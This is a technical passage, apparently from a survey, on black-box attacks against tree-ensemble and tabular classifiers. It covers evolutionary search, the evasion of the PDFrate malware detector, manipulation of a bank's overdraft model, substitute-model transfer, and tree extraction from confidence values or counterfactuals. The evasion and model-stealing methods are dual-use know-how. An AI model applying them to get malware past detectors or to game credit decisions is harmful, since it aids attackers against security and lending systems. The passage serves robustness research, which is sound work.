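Attacks that search over directions assume that every point between two inputs is itself a possible input. This is nearly true for images, but loan applications and network connections mix continuous values with categories, counts and yes/no flags, so most points on a line between two such records are impossible records. Many attacks on tabular data therefore evolve a population of candidate records instead.

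### What goes wrong between two records

Suppose a flag is 0 in the original record and 1 in a misclassified one. A tree trained on 0s and 1s usually puts its threshold at 0.5, so a binary search along the line between the records may end with the flag just above 0.5. Rounding the flag up to 1 keeps the label, because no tree has a threshold between that value and 1. But the search measures the change as about 0.5, when switching the flag is a change of 1. An attacker who minimises the measured distance would therefore choose to change the flag over changing a numerical feature by 0.8, even though the numerical change is smaller than a full switch of the flag.

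Categories cause a different problem. If a record has one column for each of two network protocols, TCP and UDP, a binary search between (1, 0) and (0, 1) first queries the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). Values equal to the 0.5 threshold go left, as 0 does, so the trees treat this point as a connection that uses neither protocol.

Features can also depend on each other. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the example of a loan of amount L at interest rate R over a term T, whose instalment must equal

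L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

The point halfway between two valid loan records can be invalid. At 1% interest a month, a loan of 10,000 over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332, and a loan of 20,000 over 60 months has one of 445. The halfway point is a loan of 15,000 over 48 months with an instalment of 388.5, but the correct instalment for that loan is 395.

An attack that ignores such rules can produce impossible records, which can make a model look more fragile than it is. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute Square Attack's success on UNSW-NB15 to the dataset's mix of categorical and continuous features, but impossible records may account for some of that success.

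One remedy is to use only values that appear in real records. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, describes an early attack by Shirazi and colleagues that replaces a subset of a phishing page's features with values from other phishing pages. Each value is possible by itself, although the combination may not be. With dozens of features, there are too many subsets to try them all, and evolutionary search is one way to choose among them.

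### How a population evolves

An evolutionary attack keeps many candidate records at once and repeats four steps, which together make up one generation:

1. **Fitness.** Query the model with each candidate and compute a number that says how promising it is. This usually combines the model's score with the distance from the original.
2. **Selection.** Keep the better candidates. In a binary tournament, for example, the attacker draws two at random and keeps the fitter one.
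3. **Crossover.** Build new records from pairs of survivors, with some feature values from one parent and the rest from the other.
4. **Mutation.** Change a few values at random, such as a category or a count.

Crossover and mutation only copy or replace values, so they work as easily on categories as on numbers. The number of queries is roughly the number of new candidates per generation times the number of generations. Square Attack and Cube also change features at random, but they improve a single candidate, so they can't combine partly successful changes from different candidates as crossover can.

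For example, suppose both features in the toy ensemble are counts from 0 to 3. Only one of the 16 possible records, (2, 2), has a positive label. A population of (2, 0), (0, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 3) has sums of −1, −1, −3 and −3, so selection keeps the first two. Crossover takes feature 1 from (2, 0) and feature 2 from (0, 2) to produce (2, 2), which flips the label.

An attacker who sees only labels gets four negative answers, which give no reason to prefer one candidate over another. Keeping two at random preserves the useful pair one time in six. The attacker can still include distance and rule violations in the fitness score, because computing them takes no queries, but neither measures how close a record is to the other class.

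Labels are more useful if the population starts on the misclassified side, as the Boundary Attack does. The search can then use the label as a pass/fail test and the distance from the original input as the fitness. In the original toy ensemble, (1.9, 1.2) and (1.3, 1.8) both have positive labels, at distances of 2.25 and 2.22 from (0, 0). Crossover can produce (1.3, 1.2), at a distance of 1.77, and one query confirms that its label is still positive.

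*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, traces the basic formulation of evolutionary attacks to the One Pixel Attack, which alters a handful of pixels, and GenAttack, which evolves a population of perturbations. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) tests GenAttack on a random forest trained on German credit data. With a tolerance of 0.2, GenAttack reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 42.9%, compared with 45.6% for NES and 44.8% for the paper's own white-box attack. These differences are about as large as the variation between data splits, so the test shows only that evolutionary search can perform about as well as the other two attacks on a forest.

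### PDF malware against a random forest

In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) used an evolutionary search to get malicious PDF files past PDFrate, a random forest that detects them. PDFrate's score is the fraction of its 1,000 trees that vote "malicious", so a mutation that changes one vote moves the score by 0.001. Xu and colleagues attacked a local re-implementation to avoid flooding the online service.

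The attack changes PDF files directly, which in turn changes their feature values. A PDF consists of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts, and each mutation deletes an object, inserts one from a harmless PDF or replaces one with another. The search does not use crossover. The attacker opens each mutated file in a virtual machine to check that it still contacts the same internet addresses as the original malware. If it does, its fitness is 0.5 minus the forest's score, so a positive value usually means success. If it doesn't, it gets the lowest possible fitness and is replaced by either the original or an earlier good variant.

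With a population of 48 and at most 20 generations, one attempt scores up to about 960 files. Xu and colleagues evaded the forest with all 500 malicious files they tried, though some needed more than one attempt. Later attempts began with mutation sequences that had worked, or nearly worked, on other files. The whole experiment took less than six days, and the virtual machines could test about 1,000 files an hour, so it used an average of fewer than 300 tests per malicious file.

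Inserting one particular page object was enough to disguise 155 of the 500 files, but the 100 hardest needed sequences of 48 to 354 mutations. In one example, adding harmless pages lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.43, mainly because it raised the number of fonts from 0 to 70. Malware authors seldom include text, so the forest had learned to associate a lack of fonts with malware.

The attack had no limit on perturbation size, so its 100% success rate can't be compared with rates measured within a fixed distance. The file with the added pages grew to 14 times its original length, though this doesn't matter to someone spreading malware. Xu and colleagues warn that hiding the scores might make their method infeasible, since selection depends on them.

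### Overdraft requests at a bank

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) attacked the random forest that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, had built to approve or reject overdrafts. The forest has 500 trees, each up to eight levels deep, and uses 46 features, 16 of which an attacker could alter. An existing white-box attack flipped the forest's decision on 75% of requests, but every altered record broke at least one of the bank's rules.

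Their own attack, CoEvA2, gives each candidate x a fitness that the search tries to minimise:

fitness(x) = 2·p(x) + distance(x) + 100 · 1/amount(x) + 1,000·violation(x).

Here p is the forest's probability for the class the attacker wants to escape, distance is the ℓ2 change, amount is the overdraft requested, and violation measures how far the record is from satisfying the rules. The last weight is the largest because an invalid record is useless. The probability term can contribute at most 2, so a larger overdraft that the bank would still reject can score better than a smaller one that it would approve. Ghamizi and colleagues report that other weights, and a version without weights, brought limited improvement.

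The attack starts with 40 copies of the request and gives their changeable features random values. In each generation, binary tournaments select half of the population, crossover produces 20 children, and each changeable feature of a child mutates with probability 1/16. Over 10,000 generations, the attack tries about 200,000 new records for one request, and makes up to 400,000 queries if it scores the survivors again each time. Running it on 4,000 rejected requests took about 24 days of computing and produced valid adversarial examples for 8.45% of them. The attack therefore made at least 2.4 million queries for each request it turned into an approval.

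### Objectives without weights

MoEvA2, the successor by Simonetto and colleagues, drops the overdraft amount and the weights. It separately minimises the model's probability for the original class, the distance from the original record, and the total rule violation. Each rule becomes a penalty that grows with the size of the breach, so the search can distinguish nearly valid records from those that are far from valid. For example, a hostname cannot be longer than the web address that contains it, so a 30-character hostname in a 25-character address has a penalty of 5.

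One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. With counts as features in the toy ensemble, (2, 0) dominates (2, 1) because both have a sum of −1 and (2, 0) is closer to the original. But (2, 0) does not dominate (1, 0), which has a worse sum but is closer to the original. MoEvA2 keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates, then fills any remaining places from the next best group. The population starts as identical copies of the original record. In trials, this worked better than starting from random values because the original already satisfies the rules.

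Simonetto and colleagues tested the attack on four random forests:

| What the forest detects | Generations | Label flipped, rules ignored | Label flipped by a valid record within the distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans that will not be repaid | 100 | 61.8% | 41.5% |
| Botnet traffic | 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| Malware | 100 | 100% | 39.3% |
| Phishing addresses | 100 | 32.1% | 31.9% |

A white-box attack that ignored the rules found valid examples for 8.5% of the phishing addresses and none of the other records. The gap between the last two columns is largest for malware, where more than half of the apparent successes were invalid or too far from the original.

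The ℓ2 distance limit was 0.2 for every forest except the botnet one, with features scaled from 0 to 1. Switching a flag moves an input by 1, and switching a category moves it by √2. Both exceed 0.2, so the successes on loans, malware and phishing addresses must come from changes to numerical features. MoEvA2 can handle categories and flags, but these three tests don't measure how well. The botnet limit was 4, which allows up to 16 switched flags.

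The rates also depend on how long the search runs. On a neural network for the botnet data, success rose from 12.9% after 100 generations to 99.5% after 500. On the forest, it was only 5.4% after 1,000. The forest may be more robust, but MoEvA2 missed some label changes, since the white-box attack flipped 13.0% of the botnet records, though none of the flips were valid. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), which also ran the attack on XGBoost, found that the number of search iterations mattered mainly on the phishing data and for XGBoost and random forests. This suggests that short runs underestimate how vulnerable tree ensembles are.

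Retraining the forests on adversarial examples from MoEvA2 reduced attack success from 41.5% to 3.9% on the loan data, but only from 39.3% to 37.7% on the malware data.

The two evolutionary attacks on tabular data, CoEvA2 and MoEvA2, rely on queries that an outsider couldn't make. Simonetto and colleagues assume that an attacker can submit only valid records, but both attacks let invalid records into the population and query the model with them to compute their fitness. The bank can do this with its own forest, but a customer can't, because the banking system would refuse an impossible request before it reached the forest.

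### A label-only attack guided by SHAP

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, return to boundary search but adapt it to mixed features. They rank the features by SHAP value and then proceed in three stages:

1. **Expansion.** Pick a feature, with the highest-ranked ones most likely, and change it at random. A number gets Gaussian noise and a category becomes another permitted category. Repeat with larger changes until the label flips.
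2. **Bisection.** Search between the last record with the original label and the first with a new one, until the two are close together.
3. **Moving back.** Take the feature that contributes most to the distance and move it part of the way back to its original value. Keep the move if the record is still misclassified, then try again.

The last stage suits discrete features because it needs no direction and undoes unnecessary changes. If every proposal in the expansion changes only one feature of the original record, the expansion can never flip the label of the toy ensemble, where both features have to change. The expansion must therefore accumulate changes, but the description leaves unclear whether it does. The pseudocode also differs from the text because it stops at the first misclassified record, which would end the third stage after one successful move.

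Kazoom and colleagues report these success rates for targeted attacks on tree models, with the average number of iterations in brackets:

| Dataset | XGBoost | CatBoost | Random forest | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover Type | 96.4% (10) | 97.1% (10) | 96.9% (10) | 97.6% (10) |
| Credit card approval | 95.8% (10) | 96.1% (10) | 95.9% (10) | 95.7% (10) |
| Titanic | 100% (6.4) | 100% (6.9) | 100% (5.7) | 100% (6.3) |
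| Balance-Scale | 100% (5.6) | 100% (7.2) | 100% (6.4) | 100% (3.3) |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% (7.3) | 100% (3.9) | 100% (3.6) | 100% (7.5) |

CatBoost is another gradient-boosting library. The attack ran for at most ten iterations, so an average of exactly 10 means every record used all ten, including those on which the attack succeeded. The average therefore probably doesn't measure how many iterations were needed to flip the label.

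The success rates are hard to interpret because Kazoom and colleagues report no perturbation sizes. With no limit on the change, an attacker can turn any record into one from another class. In two of the datasets, the features determine the correct label. In Balance-Scale, the features are the weights and distances on the two sides of a scale, and the label is which way it tips. In the tic-tac-toe data, the features describe the final board, and the label is whether the first player has won. If an attack moves enough weight to the other side of the scale, the correct label changes too, so a classifier that changes its answer to match has not made an error.

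A comparison with random changes of the same size would have helped. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes one for XGBoost on N-BaIoT, a network traffic dataset. When each standardised feature could change by up to 0.5, the attack evaded the model on 64.7% of records and random noise evaded it on 26.1%. The gap was widest, at 52 percentage points, when the limit was 0.1. These records, too, may not correspond to traffic that anyone could send, because the attack could change every feature.

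### Can SHAP values come from labels?

Kazoom and colleagues say that their attack needs only labels, but they define SHAP values as parts of the model's output f(x) and give no procedure for computing them from labels. The usual fast method for computing SHAP values on trees reads the leaves, which makes it white-box. Other methods query the model for its probability, which makes them score-based.

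SHAP values can be computed from labels alone, coded as 0 or 1, but this takes many queries. The attack starts from a reference record and replaces its features one at a time with those of the attacked record. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in output when that feature is replaced, taken over all possible orders of replacement.

Suppose the attacked record in the toy ensemble is (0, 0) and the reference is (1.5, 1.5). Changing either feature from the reference's value to the attacked record's turns the label negative, and changing the other then makes no difference, so each feature gets −1/2. If the reference is (3, 1.5), all the labels are negative and both features get 0. With scores instead of labels, feature 2 would still get −2, so the attacker could see that it matters. An attacker with only labels therefore needs reference records from other classes.

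Averaging over all orders would take about 70 trillion queries for the bank's 46 features, because it requires the output for every combination of replaced and unreplaced features. Sampling 100 random orders would take about 4,600 queries for each reference record. Kazoom and colleagues leave such queries out when they analyze the resources the attack needs. The targeted version also uses example records from the target class, such as training data.

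Even exact SHAP values don't show which way to move a feature. Their signs show only whether each feature's current value increases or decreases the output. In an appendix, Kazoom and colleagues propose shifting the highest-ranked feature in the direction of its SHAP value's sign. In the toy ensemble, both values at (0, 0) are negative when the reference is (1.5, 1.5), so this rule would lower a feature that the attacker needs to raise.

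### Comparing the query costs

Only a rough comparison is possible, because Kazoom and colleagues count iterations rather than queries. They do limit the third stage to K queries per feature, where K is the maximum number of attempts to move a feature back. With K = 10, that is at most 40 queries for Balance-Scale, which has four features, and 460 for a record with 46. Bisection adds one query per halving, and the expansion has no stated limit. If the attacker estimates SHAP values from labels, using 100 random orders and one reference record, attacking a record with 46 features takes a little over 5,000 queries, not counting the expansion.

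CoEvA2 makes at least 200,000 queries on a record of that length and also needs scores. But it cannot change 30 of the features, must satisfy the bank's rules, and keeps searching for a larger overdraft after the decision has flipped. MoEvA2's query count depends on its population size. Every 100 new candidates per generation add 10,000 queries over 100 generations, or 100,000 over the 1,000 generations it ran against the botnet forest.

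## Can the attacker train a substitute model and attack that instead?

A direct search has to start again for every new input. An attacker with many inputs to alter can instead use queries to train a substitute, a model that imitates the target, and search for adversarial examples against the substitute. The attack works only if these examples transfer, meaning that the target also misclassifies them.

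The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect some inputs of the kind the target classifies.
2. Query the target with each one and record the label.
3. Train the substitute on the labelled inputs.
4. Attack the substitute, whose parameters the attacker can read.
5. Send the altered input to the target to check that the label flips.

The first three steps happen only once. After that, each new input takes a single query, in step 5.

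### Choosing the training queries

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, start with 100 MNIST images, ask the target for their labels and train a first, poor substitute. For each image x in the training set, they then add a new one,

x + λ · sign(J(x)),

where J(x) is the gradient of the substitute's output for the label that the target gave x, and λ is 0.1. This shifts every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that changes the substitute's output the most. The attacker queries the target for the new labels, retrains the substitute and repeats.

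Each round doubles the training set, so ρ rounds starting from n images take n · 2^ρ queries. With 100 images, that is 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for σ rounds and then add only κ randomly chosen images per round, which takes

n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ)

queries. With σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 3,600 queries. They also reverse the sign of λ every three rounds.

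They trained substitutes for five targets this way and measured how often each substitute gave the same label as its target on test images:

| Substitute | Neural network | Logistic regression | SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, basic method | 78.0% | 82.2% | 79.7% | 62.8% | 81.8% |
| Neural network, both refinements | 82.9% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 48.6% | 82.5% |
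| Logistic regression, basic method | 64.9% | 72.0% | 71.6% | 38.4% | 70.7% |
| Logistic regression, both refinements | 67.9% | 78.9% | 79.2% | 41.9% | 70.9% |

The decision tree was the hardest target to imitate in every row. Papernot and colleagues suggest this is because a tree is not differentiable. But a nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the label of the most similar training image, is not differentiable either, and the neural network imitated it as well as it did the smooth models. A likelier reason is that one pixel can change a single tree's answer, while a nearest-neighbour classifier compares whole images.

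### When does a substitute save queries?

Suppose training takes T queries and a direct search takes q queries per input. For N inputs, the substitute attack takes T + N queries and the direct search takes N · q, so the substitute is cheaper when

N > T / (q − 1).

With T = 3,600 and q = 500, the query budget per record in Rossi's breast cancer test, training a substitute takes fewer total queries than direct search if the attacker has at least eight inputs. Compared with OPT, which uses 30,000 queries per input, the substitute saves queries from the first input. If a direct search needs only 50 queries per input, the substitute saves queries only with 74 or more inputs.

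This assumes that every adversarial example transfers. If only a share p does, and the attacker uses direct search for the rest, the condition becomes

N > T / (p · q − 1).

With q = 500, training a substitute saves queries overall from the 15th input onward if half of the examples transfer, and from the 74th if a tenth do. If one in 500 or fewer transfers, it never saves queries.

The comparison leaves out perturbation size, which is often larger for a transferred example than for one found by a long direct search. A transferred example with a large perturbation can still be useful as the misclassified starting point that OPT and HopSkipJump need. The attacker can also take many of the substitute's training inputs from ordinary, harmless records, which reduces the risk of an alarm on a monitored system.

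### Transfer into and out of decision trees

To measure transfer between model types, Papernot and colleagues trained a neural network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same 50,000 MNIST images, and added a sixth model that takes a majority vote of the five. They then made adversarial examples against each of the five single models and counted how many the other models misclassified.

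The decision tree was the easiest to fool. It misclassified between 47.2% and 89.3% of the examples, depending on which model they were made against, and the rate for logistic regression was 87.4%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 0.8% and 38.3%. The majority vote misclassified at most 44.1%, but it combines five different kinds of model, so this result is weak evidence about random forests. The study did not include a random forest or a boosted model.

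The high rates for the tree are partly due to the size of the changes. The attack on logistic regression and the neural network shifts every pixel up or down by 0.25, an ℓ2 distance of up to 7, compared with OPT's average of 0.551 on boosted trees. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 is likely to cross many of a tree's thresholds whatever the direction, and Papernot and colleagues don't compare the attack with random noise of the same size.

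The source models were also trained on the tree's own training data, an advantage that a real substitute would lack. The substitutes trained on queries matched the tree on only 34% to 63% of test images, depending on the version, and the study doesn't report how well their adversarial examples fooled the tree.

It does report the complete attack on two commercial services. After 800 queries, a logistic regression substitute produced examples that fooled Amazon's model 96.2% of the time and Google's 88.9%, with a maximum change of 0.3 per pixel. Amazon's model was also logistic regression, and Google had not disclosed what its service used, so these results don't show that the attack works on trees.

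To test transfer from a decision tree to other models, Papernot and colleagues needed an attack on a tree whose structure they knew. Their algorithm starts at the leaf the input reaches and moves up the tree until it finds a neighbouring branch containing a leaf of another class. It then changes only the features that separate the two leaves. The changes averaged 1.05% in ℓ1 size, compared with 11.5% for the other models, and the attack has no setting to make them larger. Transfer rates from the tree are therefore not comparable with those from the other models.

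Transfer between trees was also weaker than between smooth models. An example that barely crosses one tree's threshold for one pixel has no effect on a second tree that tests a different pixel. When Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images, more than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between any two logistic regression models, and at least 49% between any two neural networks.

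Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) write in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* that adversarial examples for parametric models, such as neural networks, often fail to transfer to nearest-neighbour classifiers, trees and forests. This seems to contradict the 47% to 89% on MNIST, but the size of the changes may explain the difference, since large changes to every pixel can fool a tree even if small, optimised ones don't.

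### What a smooth substitute misses

Suppose the attacker spreads training queries to the toy ensemble evenly over the square from 0 to 3 in both features. One ninth of the labels are positive, all of them in the middle of the square. Raising either feature makes a positive label more likely at first and then less likely, so a logistic regression substitute gives both features a weight of about zero and predicts a negative label everywhere. It agrees with the ensemble on 89% of the square, but because its prediction never changes, it has no adversarial examples to transfer.

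The agreement rate is even less informative with more features. If a positive label required five features to all lie in (1, 2], a model that always predicted a negative label would agree with the target on 99.6% of inputs. An attacker should therefore judge a substitute by how many of its adversarial examples work on the target.

A neural network can learn a closed region in the middle of the square, but it tends to round off the corners. In the toy ensemble, the nearest adversarial example is at a corner. If the network's boundary passes through (0.95, 0.95), the best attack on the network falls just short of the real box, and the target returns a negative label. The attacker can add a safety margin by moving further in the same direction, but any point past (2, 2) is outside the box again. The margin has to be smaller than the width of the box, and the attacker doesn't know that width.

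A tree substitute has boundaries of the right shape, although its thresholds may be slightly off. A tree-learning program usually puts a threshold halfway between two neighbouring training values. If those values are 0.9 and 1.2, the threshold is 1.05, and an example just past it in both features works on the target. If they are 0.7 and 1.1, the threshold is 0.9, and the example fails. The attacker can then find the true threshold to within 0.01 in six queries, using a binary search between 0.7 and 1.1 with the other feature held at 1.5.

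Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) found in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* that, against decision trees and random forests, a substitute of the same kind as the target always imitated it better than a small neural network did. Knowing the target's settings, such as its maximum depth, did not help, and forcing the substitute to use them in some cases made it improve more slowly. An attacker who correctly guesses that the target is a tree ensemble therefore gets most of the benefit of matching the substitute to the target.

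In 2016, however, Tramèr and colleagues did not expect retraining to work well on decision trees, because tree-learning programs are greedy, meaning they choose the best next split without looking further ahead. On a checkerboard with four equal squares, a single split down the middle does not separate the labels at all, but two levels of splits separate them perfectly. They did not test this expectation. The experiments of Khouna and colleagues suggest that greedy learning is less of an obstacle than Tramèr and colleagues feared, but the attacker in those experiments had more than labels to train the substitutes on. Each query also returned a counterfactual, an altered input with a different label.

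### Forests with binary features

Some classifiers use only binary features, such as whether an email contains a particular word. Every test then checks whether a feature is 0 or 1, so the attacker has no thresholds to find and only has to choose which features to flip. A simple heuristic weights each feature by its influence on the prediction and flips those with the largest weights first. In a black-box attack, the attacker can get these weights from a substitute model.

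For a linear SVM, this heuristic is exact. The SVM adds up one weight per active feature, so flipping a feature always changes the score by the same amount, and making the most useful flips first requires the fewest changes. In a forest, the effect of a flip depends on the other features. If a tree changes its vote only when two words are both present, adding either word alone has no effect, and a heuristic that tests one flip at a time gives both words a weight of zero.

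Zhang and colleagues mention a 2020 attack by another group that uses feature weights and restricts each tree's inputs and output to binary values. That group found that forests can be easier to evade than either a single SVM or an ensemble of SVMs, in both white-box and black-box settings. This contradicts the common belief that ensembles are harder to evade than single classifiers.

The black-box result applies only to binary inputs, where an attacker who sees only labels doesn't face the main obstacles of unknown thresholds, thin boxes and intervals that a step can overshoot. A forest that is easy to evade by adding or removing words may take many more queries to evade when its features are continuous. The restriction on tree outputs also excludes boosted trees, whose leaves hold many different values.

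Independent white-box tests by Kantchelian and colleagues support this ranking. On handwritten digits, tree ensembles were the most brittle of all the models they tested, including an SVM with a nonlinear kernel. So forests can have closer adversarial examples than SVMs even when features aren't restricted to binary values, at least on digits. But white-box tests don't show how many queries a black-box attacker would need to find those examples.

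### Copying a single tree exactly

Some attacks recover the target exactly. Tramèr and colleagues copied the German credit tree on BigML with a path-finding attack, which uses the confidence value in each answer to identify the leaf that produced it.

Their example is a tree that tests an object's size, from 0 to 100, and its colour. The attacker starts with a red object of size 50 and notes the identifier of the leaf it reaches. Changing the size to 0 and to 100 gives two other identifiers, so the tree must test size. Binary searches then find the thresholds at 40 and 60. The attacker sets the size back to 50 and tries every colour. Each new identifier reveals an unexplored leaf. The attacker repeats the process from each of these leaves until no new ones appear.

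For a tree with m leaves, the number of queries is at most of order

m · (d_cat · k + d_cont · m · log₂(b/ε)),

where d_cat is the number of categorical features with k values each, d_cont is the number of continuous features with a range of b, and ε is the precision of the binary search. The German credit tree has 26 leaves and 11 features. If all the features were continuous and b/ε were 1,000, the formula would give about 74,000. The attack needed only 1,722 queries, since few features have many thresholds.

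BigML also accepted incomplete inputs and, for these, returned the confidence of the node where the missing value stopped the evaluation. This let the attacker copy the tree from the top down, usually with fewer queries:

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Queries, complete inputs | Agreement on test data | Queries, incomplete inputs | Agreement on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |
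| Medical charges | 49 | 49 | 5,966 | 100% | 1,788 | 100% |
| Steak preferences | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.5% | 4,013 | 100% |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.2% | 21,808 | 99.7% |
| Tax records | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |

Copying the German credit tree takes 1,150 queries. If a direct search takes 500 queries per record, copying the tree would take fewer queries overall for an attacker with three or more records. For the tax tree, the attacker would need at least 60 records before copying took fewer queries, even with incomplete inputs.

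Some leaves in the steak and spam trees share identifiers. If both ends of a feature's range give the same identifier, the attacker assumes, sometimes wrongly, that the tree doesn't test that feature there. Rounding the confidence values makes more leaves share identifiers. On two of the trees, the attack kept working until the values were rounded to two decimal places, but on the other classification trees, rounding to three or four places severely weakened it.

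Ensembles produce the same coincidences without any rounding. In the toy ensemble, the sum is −3 at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). Starting from (0, 0), the path-finding attack would treat both features as irrelevant and return a copy with a single leaf. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that ensembles would resist extraction better than single trees, but did not test any.

They also did not test tree extraction with labels only. An older method can recover a tree from labels if all its features are binary, but the number of queries it needs grows with 2^δ, where δ is the tree's depth. The deepest tree in their experiments has 29 levels, and 2²⁹ is over 500 million. With leaf identifiers, extracting a tree with binary features takes on the order of m · d queries.

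Besides confidence values, an attacker can get such information from side channels, the traces that a computation leaves in the hardware. *TrEEStealer* (2026) presents an attack that uses them to copy trees running inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor. It copied the trees more accurately than the attack by Tramèr and colleagues on all but one dataset. But an attacker who can only send queries over the internet can't observe those traces.

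### Copying an ensemble from explanations

A lender that refuses a loan may give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the application that would have led to approval. An optimal explanation gives the smallest such change, which is also the minimal adversarial perturbation. The Tree Reconstruction Attack (TRA) by Khouna and colleagues uses these explanations to copy whole tree ensembles.

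TRA starts with the entire input space as one region and requests the nearest counterfactual to its centre. The features that differ between the centre and the counterfactual reveal thresholds, and TRA splits the region there. It repeats this in each part, requesting only counterfactuals inside that part. If a part contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same label, and the part becomes a leaf of the copy.

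In the toy ensemble, with both features between 0 and 3, TRA first queries the centre, (1.5, 1.5), which has a positive label. The explanation may be (1, 1.5), which reveals the threshold at 1 for feature 1. Every input below this threshold has a negative label, so TRA needs only one more query there. Three more splits isolate the positive box. TRA has then used nine queries, four for the splits and five to confirm that each remaining part has a single label. The copy is one tree with five leaves that gives the same label as the two-tree ensemble throughout the square.

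Let s_i be the number of thresholds on feature i. The worst-case bound that Khouna and colleagues prove simplifies to

2 · (s₁ + 1) · (s₂ + 1) · … · (s_m + 1) − 1

queries for m features. For the toy ensemble, this is 17. For ten features with nine thresholds each, it is about 20 billion. An attacker who already knew the model and only had to confirm it would need at least 2n + 1 queries, where n is the total number of thresholds, or 181 in the second case. Khouna and colleagues also prove that no other method that keeps splitting regions in this way has a better worst-case ratio between the two numbers.

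The measured counts are far lower. They tested TRA on random forests for COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants will reoffend:

| Trees in the forest | Average number of nodes | Average queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

Doubling the number of nodes increased the number of queries by only about 30%, because many nodes in a large forest are redundant. Each random forest substitute had a budget of 3,000 queries and agreed with the target on 98% to 100% of test data. Khouna and colleagues set that budget arbitrarily, so fewer queries may have been enough.

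All the forest experiments used COMPAS, which is an easy case because it has only five features, and three of them are binary, with at most one useful threshold each. The low query counts may not carry over to forests with dozens of continuous features. On single trees, TRA usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding, but the gap narrowed for large trees on the two datasets with more than 40 features.

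TRA also needs much more than a label from each query. The service must return the closest counterfactual within any region the attacker chooses, or confirm that none exists. In the experiments, an optimisation program with full access to the model did this. Many real explanation tools use heuristics that return a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest. TRA can't rely on these counterfactuals, although they were often better than the closest ones for training ordinary substitutes, probably because they were more varied. An attacker with only labels could search for each counterfactual with an attack such as OPT, but could never be sure that a region contains none.

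### Attacking the copy

Once the attacker has an exact copy, evasion becomes a white-box problem and takes no further queries. TRA's copy may be easier to attack than the original because it is a single tree. Yang and colleagues note that an exact search for the nearest adversarial example is fast on a single tree, where it only has to check each leaf, but very slow on a large ensemble. The attacker can therefore use the fast search as long as the copy is not too large.

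Copying the model this way makes little sense for attacking a single input, because a service that returns optimal counterfactuals already gives the attacker the nearest adversarial example. A copy is useful when the attacker needs something the service doesn't offer, such as the smallest change under a different norm or one that leaves certain features unchanged.

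## How much does black-box access cost compared with reading the trees?

An attacker who can read the trees, either as the model's owner or from an extracted copy, can use two well-tested methods. The first finds the exact smallest change that evades the classifier, but can take an hour or more per input. The second gets close to that minimum in a fraction of a second. Black-box attacks give only an upper bound on the smallest change, and comparing their results with those of these two methods shows how close that bound is.

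### The exact minimum as an integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues rewrite the search as a mixed-integer linear program, in which a solver minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints and some variables must be 0 or 1. Each threshold test in the ensemble gets a variable that is 1 if the input satisfies the test, and each leaf gets one that is 1 if the input reaches that leaf.

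In the toy ensemble, let p₁ be 1 if feature 1 is at most 1, and p₂ be 1 if it is at most 2. Let q₁ and q₂ do the same for feature 2. The variables a₁, a₂ and a₃ stand for tree A's leaves in order of increasing feature 1, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ for tree B's. Tree A has these constraints:

- p₁ ≤ p₂, because a value of at most 1 is also at most 2.
- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1, because an input reaches exactly one leaf.
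- a₁ = p₁ and a₂ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − a₃, which tie each leaf to the tests on the path to it.

Tree B has matching constraints. One more constraint demands a positive label:

−a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − b₁ + b₂ − b₃ − 1 ≥ 0.

For the ℓ2 norm, the solver minimises the squared distance from (0, 0), which is

(4 − p₁ − 3p₂) + (4 − q₁ − 3q₂).

The first bracket equals 0 if feature 1 stays at or below 1, equals 1 if it must move into the interval (1, 2], and equals 4 if it must exceed 2. Only a₂ = b₂ = 1 satisfies the label constraint, so the smallest squared distance is 2 and the minimal perturbation is √2 ≈ 1.41.

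The program grows in proportion to the ensemble, but the time needed to solve it can grow exponentially. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding an input with a given label, at any distance, is NP-complete. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as "a or not b or c". Each clause becomes a tree, and each variable becomes a feature that counts as true when it is above 0.5. With 13 clauses, a tree returns −13 if its clause is false and +1 otherwise. A single false clause makes the sum negative, so any input with a positive sum satisfies every clause.

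The program can also include constraints that keep records valid. If K columns encode one category, a single constraint forces exactly one of them to be 1. The exact method then returns the nearest valid record, whereas most black-box attacks have to penalise or discard invalid ones.

### The leaf-tuple attack

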